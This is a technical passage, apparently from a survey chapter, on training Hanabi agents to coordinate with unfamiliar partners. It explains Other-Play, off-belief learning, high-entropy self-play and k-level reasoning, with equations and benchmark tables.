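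2. Play the test partners with each other and with a simple fixed policy. If the fixed policy does well with all of them, the pool does not test adaptation. Check low scores for sabotage by counting plays of cards that the player knew to be unplayable.
3. Keep the training and test pools apart. A new random seed is not enough when both pools come from the same method. Settle all training choices before using the test pool.
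4. For each partner, report its score with its own copy, the best score that any agent has achieved with it, and the tested agent's score. Include the bomb-out rate.
5. Give the average and its weights, and beside it the lowest score and the largest regret. These can come from different partners. The self-play Rainbow agent in the table above scored lowest with Internal, at 3.76 points, but its largest regret was with IGGI, where it scored 4.08 and another agent had reached 16.85.

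## Training agents to avoid private conventions

A designer whose agent fails with unfamiliar partners can change how it learns, even without outside partners to train with. In zero-shot coordination, every designer uses the same learning rule, so a better rule changes both players. Researchers have tried relabelling the game during training, stopping agents from reading meaning into past moves, and making agents act more randomly while they learn.

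### Relabelling the partner's game

Other-Play trains an agent with a copy of itself that knows the game under different names. Hu and colleagues define a symmetry $\phi$ as a one-to-one relabelling of states $s$, actions $a$ and observations $o$ that leaves the game unchanged:

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a), \quad R(\phi(s), \phi(a), \phi(s')) = R(s, a, s'), \quad O(\phi(o) \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = O(o \mid s, a).$$

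A relabelling is a symmetry of the game only if it leaves the rewards and the probabilities of each next state and observation unchanged. In Hanabi, swapping red and green everywhere (deck, stacks, hands and hints) gives the same game. Swapping 1s and 5s changes the game, because stacks run upwards and each colour has three 1s but only one 5.

A symmetry also relabels policies. If $\pi$ plays its newest card after a "red" hint and $\phi$ swaps red and green, then $\phi(\pi)$ plays its newest card after a "green" hint. Other-Play looks for the pair that does best when a random symmetry relabels one of the two players:

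$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\,\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of known symmetries, all equally likely. If $\Phi$ contains only the relabelling that changes nothing, this is ordinary self-play.

Before each training game, the program randomly picks one of the 120 orderings of the five colours for each player separately, and uses it to relabel the colours in everything that player sees and does. When one player hints "green", the partner may see a "blue" hint pointing at blue cards, and a blue stack as high as the first player's green one. The partner still gets the hint's grounded information, but the players can't use "green" itself to mean "discard your first card", because the partner sees a random colour in its place. Ranks aren't relabelled, so agents can still build conventions on them, as Rank Bot does.

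In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1.0 levers is a symmetry, while the 0.9 lever always maps to itself. A policy that pulls one particular 1.0 lever matches its relabelled partner one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.9 under every relabelling, so Other-Play picks it.

The method needs someone to list the symmetries. This is easy for five colours of card, but much harder for the unfamiliar traffic situations that Hu and colleagues use to motivate the problem. Even with a complete list, agents can still learn conventions that treat every colour alike, such as the earlier example in which any colour hint means "play your fifth card".

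### When several policies are equally good

Hu and colleagues argued that no learning rule could do better than Other-Play if designers share no labels. They assumed in their proof that the objective has a single best policy. Treutlein and colleagues formalized the setting and found that this assumption can fail.

In the label-free coordination game, each designer receives the same problem with its names randomly shuffled, trains a pair of policies on it, and contributes the policy for one player. The label-free coordination problem is to find the learning algorithm that gives the highest expected score when every designer uses it.

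Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. Players earn 1 for choosing the same lever and lose 1 for choosing different levers, and before the second round each sees what the other chose in the first. Without labels, they can only choose at random in round one. (Treutlein and colleagues' version of Other-Play also swaps the players themselves, which rules out "the first player leads".) If the levers matched, both players can repeat their choice, or both can switch to the other lever. Either rule guarantees a second match. If the levers did not match, the players have to guess again, which earns 0 on average. The expected totals are

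$$\text{same rule: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{one repeats, one switches: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 0) = -\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The rules "repeat" and "switch" both maximise the Other-Play objective. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, some training runs learned one rule and some learned the other, so agents from separate runs were often incompatible. If half the runs learn each rule, agents paired across runs score zero on average.

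In Hanabi, agents trained with basic Other-Play score over eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that this gap has the same cause, and that better optimisation would not remove it. The "play your fifth card" agent supports their view. But the gap almost disappeared among Hu and colleagues' simplest networks, so network design must also affect which of the equally good policies training finds.

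Adding a tie-breaking rule repairs Other-Play. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, gives each a number, and keeps the one with the highest number. A policy's number is the average output of a neural network over the game histories that the policy produces. The network has random weights, which all designers generate from the same seed. Each history is relabeled before it enters the network, so that the original lever labels don't affect the result. The first lever to appear becomes 0, the next new one becomes 1, and so on. Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies per game and gave each of ten simulated designers 32 to choose from. The chosen policies came close to the best possible cross-play score. They also proved that Other-Play with suitable tie-breaking is optimal for the label-free problem.

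However, the seed determines whether everyone repeats or everyone switches. Agreeing on a seed is itself an arbitrary convention, between the designers instead of the agents. Treutlein and colleagues therefore concluded that the label-free problem was the wrong formalisation, because its optimal solution depends on the kind of agreement that zero-shot coordination was supposed to exclude.

In this game, designers could break the tie less arbitrarily by preferring the simpler policy, which would probably be "repeat". That does not always help. In a second example, one player has an unrelated extra task in a later round, which makes the two players distinguishable. Under Other-Play, one of them is then designated to change levers after a mismatch, although neither is the obvious choice. Treutlein and colleagues would rather have both players choose at random again. But that policy scores lower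 on the Other-Play objective, so no tie-break among the best policies can select it.

Treutlein and colleagues' revised requirement lets designers agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not on random seeds, parameters or code. Each designer then writes the program independently. Designers could agree to relabel the colours at random, for example, but not to share a seed for breaking ties. Treutlein and colleagues admit that the boundary between an idea and a detail is vague, and they give no formal version of the requirement. The closest thing to a direct test is Wolski and colleagues' comparison of Other-Play implementations in Yokai, where implementation details made almost no difference.

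### Learning the relabellings from self-play

Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, removed the need for a list of symmetries. Their relabellings may change the rules of the game, provided that they turn every optimal self-play policy into another optimal one:

$$\Phi^{ER} = \{\phi : \phi(\pi) \in \Pi^*\ \text{for every}\ \pi \in \Pi^*\}.$$

Here $\Pi^*$ contains the highest-scoring policies among those that try every action with some probability and favour the more valuable ones. Without that randomness, some situations would never arise, and the definition would not restrict how $\phi$ relabels them.

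Every symmetry of the game meets this condition, and so do some other relabellings. Suppose two players earn a point immediately if both choose action 0, and one step later if both choose action 1. The actions lead to different states, so swapping them is not a symmetry of the game. But the total reward is the same, so the swap turns one optimal convention into the other. Using Other-Play with this larger set of relabellings prepares an agent for partners who follow either convention.

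In the Hanabi experiment, each of five simulated designers worked separately:

1. Train six agents by self-play.
2. Choose 64 swaps of two actions at random. For each, train a network to relabel the observations so that the six agents still score well after the swap.
3. Keep the 11 relabellings that preserve the agents' scores best.
4. Train five new agents with Other-Play over these relabellings, and enter the one with the highest score.

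| Training method | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-Play, all 120 colour orderings | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-Play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

Eleven learned relabellings gave scores 13 points higher than the full list of true ones, which suggests that most of the clashes among these agents had nothing to do with colour names. But the size of the gain depends on a weak baseline. Other-Play agents in the *Off-Belief Learning* experiments, which were trained with a different learning algorithm and an auxiliary task, averaged 21.77 points when paired with each other. The 13-point gain also comes from only five agents, which make ten pairs.

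The method did less well in Overcooked V2, a version of the kitchen game in which the cooks have different information. Mean cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play scores fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between the two narrowed mainly because self-play got much worse.

Muglich and colleagues' method still fails when no relabelling of actions and observations turns one incompatible policy into the other, as with "repeat" and "switch" in the game with two levers and two rounds. The relabellings also depend heavily on the self-play agents that the designer starts with, because a convention absent from that sample cannot influence them.

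### Reading past moves as if they were random

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no symmetries. In self-play, an agent learns how to interpret its partner's past moves together with what to expect the partner to do next. Off-belief learning separates the two. The agent interprets past moves as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had made them, and assumes that both players will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on.

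Let $\tau^i$ be everything player $i$ has seen and done, and let $B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)$ be the probabilities of the possible full histories $\tau$, hidden cards included, if $\pi_0$ had made every move. The value of an action $a$ is

$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\big[R(s, a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big],$$

where $s$ is the current state in $\tau$, $\tau'$ is the history after the action, and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the score that $\pi_1$ can expect from there. The new policy then chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/T)$, where a low temperature $T$ makes it nearly always take the best one.

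In the earlier example, Ana hinted "green" with no cards on the table. Based on grounded information alone, Ben has a 3/10 chance of holding a playable card, but through self-play he can learn to infer from Ana's habits that he certainly has one.

With a random $\pi_0$, Ben can't make that inference, because a random player's choice of hint is no evidence about whether the card is playable. His estimate stays at 3/10 whatever Ana usually does, so he should not play the card. Ana expects him to reason this way, so if she wants him to play it, she hints "1" instead, because a 1 is safe to play whatever its colour. Later in the game, when only some cards of each rank are playable, she may need to give two hints.

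Hu and colleagues prove that $\pi_0$ and the temperature determine $\pi_1$ uniquely, because the interpretation of the past never depends on $\pi_1$. On the last move of the game, the values follow from $\pi_0$ alone, and they determine the policy for that move. That policy determines the values one move earlier, and so on back to the start. Separate runs should therefore reach the same policy without coordination.

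Agents trained with off-belief learning still communicate. In one small game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Bob can also decline to guess and take 0.5. Alice can switch on a light, end the game for 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Self-play agents use the light as a code, but the code can differ between runs, so pairs from separate runs score either 10 or −10. An off-belief agent playing Bob learns nothing from the light, so a guess is worth zero on average and it does better to decline. Removing the barrier earns 10 − 5 = 5, more than Alice's other options, and off-belief agents from separate runs all learned to do it.

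### Adding conventions one level at a time

Grounded play wastes useful evidence, because real partners do not hint at random. Hu and colleagues recover some of it by repeating the procedure. A level-2 player interprets past moves as if a level-1 player had made them, a level-3 player as if a level-2 player had, and so on.

Here is an example with invented figures. Later in the game, grounded information gives Ben's green card a 30% chance of being playable. A level-1 partner would have hinted "green" 20% of the time if the card were playable and 5% of the time if it were not. After the hint, a level-2 player puts the chance at

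$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.05} \approx 0.63.$$

Another designer's level-2 agent would reach the same figure, since both start from the same level 1.

| Level, two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

The level-1 agents' behaviour fits the theory. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. For another 28% or so they knew only the rank, but those cards were safe to play whatever their colour. At higher levels the agents relied more on what their partners' choices implied.

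The gap between self-play and cross-play widens from 0.07 to 0.34 points, although in theory there should be none. One source of error is the network that guesses the hidden cards. It learns from games at one level, but training then uses it on games at the next, where players reach different positions. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) deliberately worsened the problem by playing with two lives and letting impossible hands corrupt the agent's input. The share of turns on which the network produced a possible hand fell to about 83%, but it stayed above 99.5% when half of the network's training games came from the next level's policy.

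Off-belief learning needs a simulator that the builder can set to any state, which is possible for a card game but not for many real systems. On each turn of a real training game, the network guesses the player's hidden hand. The simulator sets up an imaginary game with that hand, plays the agent's move and the partner's reply, and returns the rewards for the agent to learn from. Giving ordinary agents the grounded probabilities as an extra input would not replace this procedure, because, as Hu and colleagues point out, those agents would still develop private conventions.

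Off-belief learning also relies on players moving in turn. If two players choose simultaneously in a single round, there are no past moves to reinterpret, and the method becomes ordinary self-play. A designer can avoid this by ordering the moves artificially and hiding the first move from the second player, but the order may change the resulting policy.

The most serious drawback of off-belief learning is that its agents ignore useful conventions that arise during play. A game by Muglich and colleagues, with three levers and two rounds, illustrates this. If both players chose the same lever in round one, they can repeat it in round two. If they chose different levers, both can switch to the unused one. Other-Play finds this policy, which always matches in round two and averages 4/3 matches per game. Off-belief agents treat the first choices as random and keep choosing uniformly, so they average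 only 2/3. In Hanabi, a person whose partner has twice hinted at a newly drawn playable card may well trust the third such hint more. An off-belief agent keeps interpreting the hint as its level prescribes. Hu and colleagues list this kind of adaptation among the human abilities that their method lacks.

### Making self-play more random

Forkel and colleagues reached higher two-player cross-play scores than any of these methods by changing one setting in ordinary self-play. Many learning algorithms reward an agent slightly for keeping its choices random. The measure of randomness is entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, and a coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the reward. When training settles, the probability of each action satisfies

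$$\pi(a \mid \tau^i) \propto \exp\!\big(Q_\pi(a \mid \tau^i)/\alpha\big).$$

This has the same form as the off-belief policy, but here $Q_\pi$ is computed assuming that the partner chose their past moves by following $\pi$. Private codes are therefore still possible if they are valuable enough to persist despite the noise.

Two players who earn 1 point for choosing the same of two levers show how a code can die out. If the partner pulls the left lever with probability $x$, left is worth $x$ and right is worth $1 - x$. At a settled policy,

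$$x = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2x-1)/\alpha}}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.3$, training can settle at about 95% left or about 95% right, and separate runs may settle on different levers. Above $\alpha = 0.5$, the only solution is $x = 0.5$. If one agent slightly prefers a lever, its partner gains less from matching that preference than it loses by acting less randomly, so the preference fades.

Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game with finitely many states, actions and rounds has such a threshold. Above it, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats symmetric options alike. The proof assumes an idealised learner that stores a separate number for every action in every situation and follows the exact gradient continuously. An earlier version also covered learning in finite, noisy steps, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part and now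 offer it as a conjecture. Neither version covers neural networks, so the evidence for Hanabi has to come from experiments.

Very random agents play badly, so the second half of the method is to remove the randomness after training by having the agent always take its most probable action. This keeps the symmetry and can recover most of the lost points, because even a noisy policy may rank the actions correctly.

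The effect on two-player cross-play, from 15.45 to 24.45, was the smallest of all. Larger teams of ordinary self-play agents had failed almost completely:

| Players | Self-play, low $\alpha$ | Cross-play, low $\alpha$ | Self-play, high $\alpha$ | Cross-play, high $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

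The low entropy coefficient was 0.01, and the high one was 0.05 for three and four players and 0.08 for five. A different network raised the five-player cross-play score to 23.59. Forkel and colleagues first picked the best of ten values in two-player games, then trained new agents for the final results so that a lucky first set would not inflate them. They also trained six levels of off-belief learning, which scored 24.30 in two-player cross-play but took more than 240 hours per run, compared with more than 40 for high-entropy self-play.

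Designers do not have to agree on the exact entropy coefficient. Agents trained with different coefficients cooperated almost perfectly when both values were high and fairly close. This fits Treutlein and colleagues' revised requirement, which forbids sharing parameters, because each team can raise the entropy on its own until self-play and cross-play scores meet.

Another setting can undo the effect. It controls how far training relies on rewards actually received instead of the network's own predictions of the score. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, lowering this setting from 0.9 to 0.5 left self-play at 24.43 but cut cross-play to 7.94. Raising it to 1 cut both to 14.96. Forkel and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate prediction can accidentally favour one of two equivalent options, which the policy then learns to prefer. In the same experiment, four agents trained with $\alpha$ at 0.01 and the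 other setting at its usual 0.9 averaged 22.78 in cross-play. The four in the main experiment averaged 15.45 with what appear to be the same settings. Either the averages vary a lot between sets of four, or some unreported difference matters.

The effect of the entropy reward can also depend on how the software applies it. The theorem concerns a reward for randomness in the current decision, but some algorithms also reward an agent for reaching situations where its future choices will be random. Forkel and colleagues constructed a game in which this second reward makes agents more likely to settle on an arbitrary convention, however large the coefficient.

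### Games where randomness does not help

High-entropy training fails when cooperation is worthwhile only with a reliable partner. In Forkel and colleagues' version of the pet game, showing Bob the pet lowers the score by 3 points, and Alice can still end the game for 1 point. If Bob guesses correctly with probability $p$ and his only mistakes are wrong guesses, showing him the pet earns $20p - 10 - 3$ points on average. This exceeds 1 point when $p$ is above 0.7, and high-entropy agents learned to show the pet. When the penalty is 8 points, $p$ has to exceed 0.95. With that penalty, an entropy coefficient high enough to prevent private codes made Bob too unreliable, so Alice ended the game and the agents earned 1 point instead of the 2 that strangers could safely have earned. Removing the randomness after training does not help, because Alice has already learned to prefer ending the game.

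High entropy stops agents from breaking a tie arbitrarily, but it doesn't lead them to the option that avoids the tie. Forkel and colleagues describe three options with rewards of 3, 3 and 2 if both players choose the same one. Strangers should agree on the third. But when partners choose almost at random, the first two have a higher expected reward, so the trained agents choose between those two and average 1.5. By the same reasoning, high-entropy agents in Hu and colleagues' lever game would slightly prefer the nine 1.0 levers to the odd one, and would match only one time in nine.

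In Yokai, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the agents were too random to learn the game. Lauffer and colleagues found that higher entropy improved cross-play in Hanabi with three or four colours, but cross-play scores stayed very low in the two more complicated Overcooked kitchens. Forkel and colleagues obtained better cross-play in such kitchens with entropy coefficients as high as 0.5, while the earlier Overcooked studies they know of went no higher than 0.1. Lauffer and colleagues may not have raised the coefficient far enough.

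### Does this answer the overlap criticism?

The criticism of self-play applies less to Hanabi when agents are trained with high entropy. This training needs no list of symmetries, special simulator or outside partners, so an almost ordinary algorithm can find policies that play excellently with their copies and are also suitable for coordinating with strangers. These two aims barely conflict in Hanabi, whereas the payoffs in the lever game force a choice between the best self-play score and compatibility with strangers.

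The original ad-hoc requirement still includes partners trained with a low coefficient, which keep their private codes. Such partners are likely to be common, because the low coefficient gave the better self-play score at every player count from two to five. A designer who looks only at that score will choose the setting that produces incompatible agents.

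## K-level reasoning as a training method

Cui and colleagues proposed another way to keep private codes out of Hanabi. Their method starts from a partner that moves at random and builds better players on top of it, one step at a time. Level 0 is the random player, level 1 is a best response to level 0, level 2 is a best response to level 1, and so on:

$$\pi_0 = \text{random legal moves}, \qquad \pi_k = BR(\pi_{k-1}).$$

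Economists use k-level reasoning to describe how people think about each other's choices. As a training method, it does not need a list of symmetries, as Other-Play does, or a simulator that the builder can set to any state, as off-belief learning does.

### Steps of reasoning in people

The standard example is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15. Players who followed the reasoning to its end would all pick 0. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that the group average in experiments is usually between 20 and 35.

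*Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) studied how each of 88 people played 16 different guessing games, with no feedback between games. For 43 of them, a single rule exactly predicted the person's guesses in at least seven games. Twenty of these fitted level 1, twelve level 2, three level 3, and eight the equilibrium. A later review, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2013), reports that such models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does. First responses matter most when strangers play together, which is one reason to try k-level reasoning in Hanabi.

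Camerer and colleagues prefer a variant called a cognitive hierarchy, in which each level answers a mix of all the lower levels. If $f(h)$ is the share of people who reason $h$ steps, a level-$k$ player believes that the share of level-$h$ players is

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{f(0) + \dots + f(k-1)}, \qquad h < k.$$

They take $f$ to be a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is its mean, and find that a mean of 1.5 steps fits many games. A level-2 player then expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1, so the expected average is 40 and the best guess is 27 instead of 22.

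When each level responds only to the level directly below it, strategies can also cycle. Camerer and colleagues describe a game in which firms decide whether to enter a market of known size. Under k-level reasoning, the odd levels enter exactly those markets that the even levels avoid, and this alternation continues however many levels are added.

### What a hint tells each level

Suppose red 1, green 1 and blue 1 are on the table. Ana tells Ben that one of his cards is a 2, and Ben can see no other 2s. The deck has ten 2s, six of them red, green or blue, so given the grounded information, the card is playable with probability 0.6.

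A level-1 Ben has only ever played with a random partner. If that partner gives this hint with probability $u$ whatever the card's colour, the hint tells him nothing further:

$$\frac{0.6\,u}{0.6\,u + 0.4\,u} = 0.6.$$

(This is very slightly too tidy. Cui and colleagues' random player chooses among legal moves, and a hand with fewer different colours or ranks allows fewer hints, so each of them is a little more likely.)

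A level-1 agent can therefore take a hint at face value, but it has no reason to give one, because its partner will keep moving at random. Hu and colleagues identify this as the main difference from off-belief learning, which treats only the partner's past moves as random and assumes good play from then on. In self-play, level-1 off-belief agents average almost 21 points, while Cui and colleagues' level-1 agents average about 4.

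Level 2 has a partner that acts on grounded information, so it learns to give informative hints. Only level 3 has a partner whose hints are worth interpreting. Say that a level-2 Ana gives this hint 30% of the time when the card is playable and 5% of the time when it is not. A level-3 Ben should then put the chance that it is playable at

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.05} = 0.9.$$

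This is a convention, but one with a reason behind it.

Everyone who starts from the same level 0 gets the same hierarchy only if they break ties between equally good actions in the same way. In Camerer and colleagues' model, players choose between such actions with equal probability, whereas a trained network usually settles on one. In the lever game, each of the nine 1.0 levers earns 0.1 on average with a random partner, and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09. Level 1 settles on one of the nine, every higher level chooses the same lever, and a separate run will probably settle on a different one. Hu and colleagues note that hierarchies of this kind are bound to fail in that game.

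A near-tie between actions can cause the same problem. Hu and colleagues also tried a cognitive hierarchy in the pet game, where Alice can use a light as a code or give up 5 points to show Bob the animal. At level 1 the agents ended the game for 1 point. At higher levels they used the light, and agents from separate runs scored either 10 or −10 together. Exact k-level reasoning would do better, because a level-1 Bob guesses correctly when he can see the pet, so a level-2 Alice should show it to him. Learning error is a likely explanation. For a level-1 Bob, guessing from the light is worth 0 and declining is worth 0.5, so a small error is enough to make him guess. Alice at the next level can then earn 10 points by using the light as a code that matches whichever guesses he happens to make.

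### The first attempts in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues had tried both kinds of hierarchy before Cui and colleagues did, and reported that neither worked. They trained one level at a time, with three runs of each method. A team with a random partner always loses all three lives, so Hu and colleagues let the agents keep the points they had earned during training. Otherwise level 1 would have had almost nothing to learn from.

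The best k-level agents, at level 9, averaged 10.26 points in self-play and 6.87 in cross-play. From level 3 upwards, odd levels did better than even ones, and at level 10 the cross-play score fell to 2.05. The paper does not explain this alternation, though it resembles the circles in the market-entry game. The cognitive hierarchy did worse, with a best cross-play score of 2.48. Training five levels also took several days, on hardware that brought ordinary agents to 23 points in under 20 hours.

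### Training one level at a time, or all at once

Cui and colleagues repeated the sequential method with five levels. They trained level 1 for 24 hours, froze it, trained level 2 with it for another 24 hours, and so on. Then they tried a synchronous version:

1. A server stores a randomly initialised network for each level.
2. One machine per level fetches its own policy and that of the level below. (Level 1 plays with the random player.)
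3. Each machine trains its policy towards a best response to that partner.
4. Every 50 training updates, it sends its new policy to the server and fetches the latest version of its partner.
5. After 24 hours, all the levels stop together.

This takes one day instead of five, though it uses five machines, so it saves waiting time and not computation.

The table shows each level's average score with three kinds of partner: the level below from the same run, the level below from another run, and the same level from another run.

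| Level | Sequential: own level below | Sequential: another run's level below | Sequential: same level, another run | Synchronous: own level below | Synchronous: another run's level below | Synchronous: same level, another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.66 | 7.15 | 10.08 | 9.95 | 9.81 | 15.67 |
| 3 | 17.99 | 12.62 | 13.10 | 19.27 | 18.85 | 20.67 |
| 4 | 21.41 | 15.48 | 14.18 | 22.61 | 22.45 | 21.05 |
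| 5 | 22.77 | 17.04 | 17.17 | 23.47 | 23.16 | 22.14 |

When its level-4 partner comes from another run, level 5 loses 5.7 points with sequential training and 0.3 with synchronous training. The sequential loss first appears at level 3, as expected from the example with Ana and Ben, since that is the first level whose partner gives hints intentionally.

The usual comparison of self-play with cross-play would not have revealed this problem, because sequential level-5 agents score about the same in both, averaging 16.97 points with copies of themselves and 17.17 with level-5 agents from other runs. A k-level agent trains with the level below it rather than with copies of itself, so any check for private conventions has to use that pairing as the baseline.

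Synchronous training also doesn't account for all of the improvement over the earlier attempts. Hu and colleagues' sequentially trained level-5 agents averaged 6.14 points in cross-play, while Cui and colleagues' averaged 17.17 with the same basic method. That 11-point difference must come from other differences in the training set-up, and Cui and colleagues attribute some of it to modern engineering practice. Training the levels together added another five points.

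The levels do not correspond to the steps of reasoning that economists find in people. A synchronous level-1 agent averages 4.55 points in cross-play, and a level-2 agent is still weak. Someone who reasons one or two steps ahead in a guessing game surely plays Hanabi better than that. A random player is therefore a convenient, neutral starting point for training but a poor model of a human beginner.

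### Lost lives and nonsensical values

Bombing out, which ends a game early with a score of zero, accounts for roughly three-quarters of the points that sequential agents lose when they play with unfamiliar partners. Level-5 agents trained by either method bomb out in 0.4% of games with the level-4 agent from their own run. With another run's level-4 agent, the rate is 19.8% for sequential agents and 0.6% for synchronous ones. Sequential agents average 17.04 points with these unfamiliar partners, so the games that don't bomb out must average about 17.04 / 0.802 ≈ 21.2, compared with about 22.9 with their own partner. The 19.8% has a reported error of 18 percentage points, which suggests that some pairs failed very often and others hardly at all.

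To find the cause, Cui and colleagues looked at the agents' Q-values, the network's estimates of how many more points each possible move will bring. In more than 90% of the bomb-outs, the agent gave a positive value to the play that lost the game and negative values to hinting and discarding, which would have been safe. They take this as a sign that the agent was in a kind of position it had never encountered in training, where its estimates are meaningless.

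The positive value is weak evidence for that, because an agent that had misread a hint would also expect its play to succeed. The negative values are stronger evidence, because a safe move should have a negative value only if the agent expects to lose more points later than it gains. An agent that bombs out in one game in 250 with its usual partner has no good reason to expect that.

### Why a changing partner helps

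A sequential agent learns to play with one frozen partner, while a synchronous agent's partner keeps changing during training. Cui and colleagues think the changes help because the agent sees a wider range of positions, so fewer are unfamiliar later, and because it learns to infer less from its partner's moves.

The paper argues that an agent training alongside another network meets a series of different partners, most of them more random than the final one. At the start of training, the network's value estimates are all small, so its choices are close to random, and they become less random as it learns. Even if every version were completely predictable, the series as a whole would not be, because different versions make different moves in the same position.

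In the earlier example, a finished level-2 Ana hints "2" 30% of the time when the card is playable and 5% of the time when it isn't. Suppose that an early version of Ana gave the hint 10% of the time in both cases, and that Ben learns equally from both versions. The averages are then 20% and 7.5%, and the chance that his card is playable becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.075} = 0.8.$$

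Ben still learns something from Ana's choice, but his confidence is lower than the 0.9 he would infer from the finished version alone. The rest has to come from grounded information, which is the same in every run.

Cui and colleagues tested this second effect by training networks to guess a player's hidden cards from the course of the game. One network learned from games played by the final level-1 policy, the other from games played by a set of versions saved throughout its training. The prediction error (cross-entropy) was 1.58 for the final policy and 1.70 for the set, so a changing partner's moves do reveal less about the hidden cards. If those figures are per card and use natural logarithms, a hidden card was as uncertain as a choice among 4.9 equally likely cards for the final policy and 5.5 for the set.

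That supports the explanation but does not settle it. The test covers only level 1, whose hints have little purpose anyway, and no experiment separates wider experience from weaker inference. Training a level sequentially with saved versions of the level below could separate them, because it would provide the variety without the simultaneous training. If that level did as well in cross-play as a level trained simultaneously, the variety would be the cause. The explanation also fits Forkel and colleagues' later finding that making agents more random during self-play is enough to remove most private codes.

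The trained agents are still somewhat fragile. Synchronous level-5 agents score about 1.3 points lower with each other than with their own level 4. Cui and colleagues also point out that level $k$ trains only with level $k-1$ but then has to play with level $k+1$, which may lead the game into positions level $k$ has not practised.

*K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "k-level" in a different sense. Each agent's training update accounts for how its teammates are about to change, so that a team that trains together coordinates sooner. The experiments use StarCraft battles and simulated robots, and the aim is to improve joint training, not play with strangers.

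### Adding a best response to the whole hierarchy

Cui and colleagues' final method, SyKLRBR (synchronous k-level reasoning with a best response), trains one more agent at the same time. This agent plays with all the levels, and it is the one that takes part in the tests. With five levels above the random player, the share of its training games with level $j$ is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-1}}{(5 - j)!}.$$

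That gives about 37% each to levels 5 and 4, 18% to level 3, 6% to level 2, and almost nothing to the rest. The agent doesn't know its partner's level, so it gains by adjusting to its partner during the game.

Cui and colleagues also ran a synchronous cognitive hierarchy, weighted so that most partners come from levels 1 and 2. It did worse than plain synchronous k-level training on every measure. They suggest this is because even the top agent plays mostly with weak partners, and because hints from a mix of weak partners are unreliable, which also discourages the agent from hinting.

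The table puts these methods beside Other-Play and off-belief learning, and includes scores with Color Bot, Rank Bot and Clone Bot.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Color Bot | Rank Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | – | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.00 |
| K-level, sequential, level 5 | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
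| K-level, synchronous, level 5 | 22.29 | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 | 15.86 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, synchronous, level 5 | 21.65 | 21.42 | 14.13 | 15.12 | 14.59 |
| SyKLRBR | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 |

(Other-Play has no score with Rank Bot because Rank Bot is itself an Other-Play agent.)

Adding the best response raised the cross-play score by 1.15 points over synchronous training alone. The gains with the bots were smaller, from 0.4 to 1.1 points, and the gain with Color Bot was within the margin of error. Synchronous k-level scores with all three bots rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points from level 4 to level 5, the highest level in the paper, so more levels might have helped.

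Cui and colleagues describe SyKLRBR's 16.59 with Clone Bot as the best result so far, ahead of 16.00 for off-belief learning. The 16.00 matches the conference version of Hu and colleagues' paper, but a later version gives 16.76, which would put off-belief learning level or slightly ahead. Hu and colleagues' paper also gives the sequential agents' Color Bot and Rank Bot scores the other way round from Cui and colleagues' tables, so the scores must be mislabelled in one of the two papers. If the mistake is in Cui and colleagues' tables and affects the other k-level rows too, it changes little for SyKLRBR, whose scores with the two bots are only 0.6 points apart.

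### Agreement between runs is not enough

SyKLRBR agents score 5.7 to 6.7 points less with the three bots than they do in cross-play. Cui and colleagues had picked these bots as workable partners, so impossible partners can't explain the loss.

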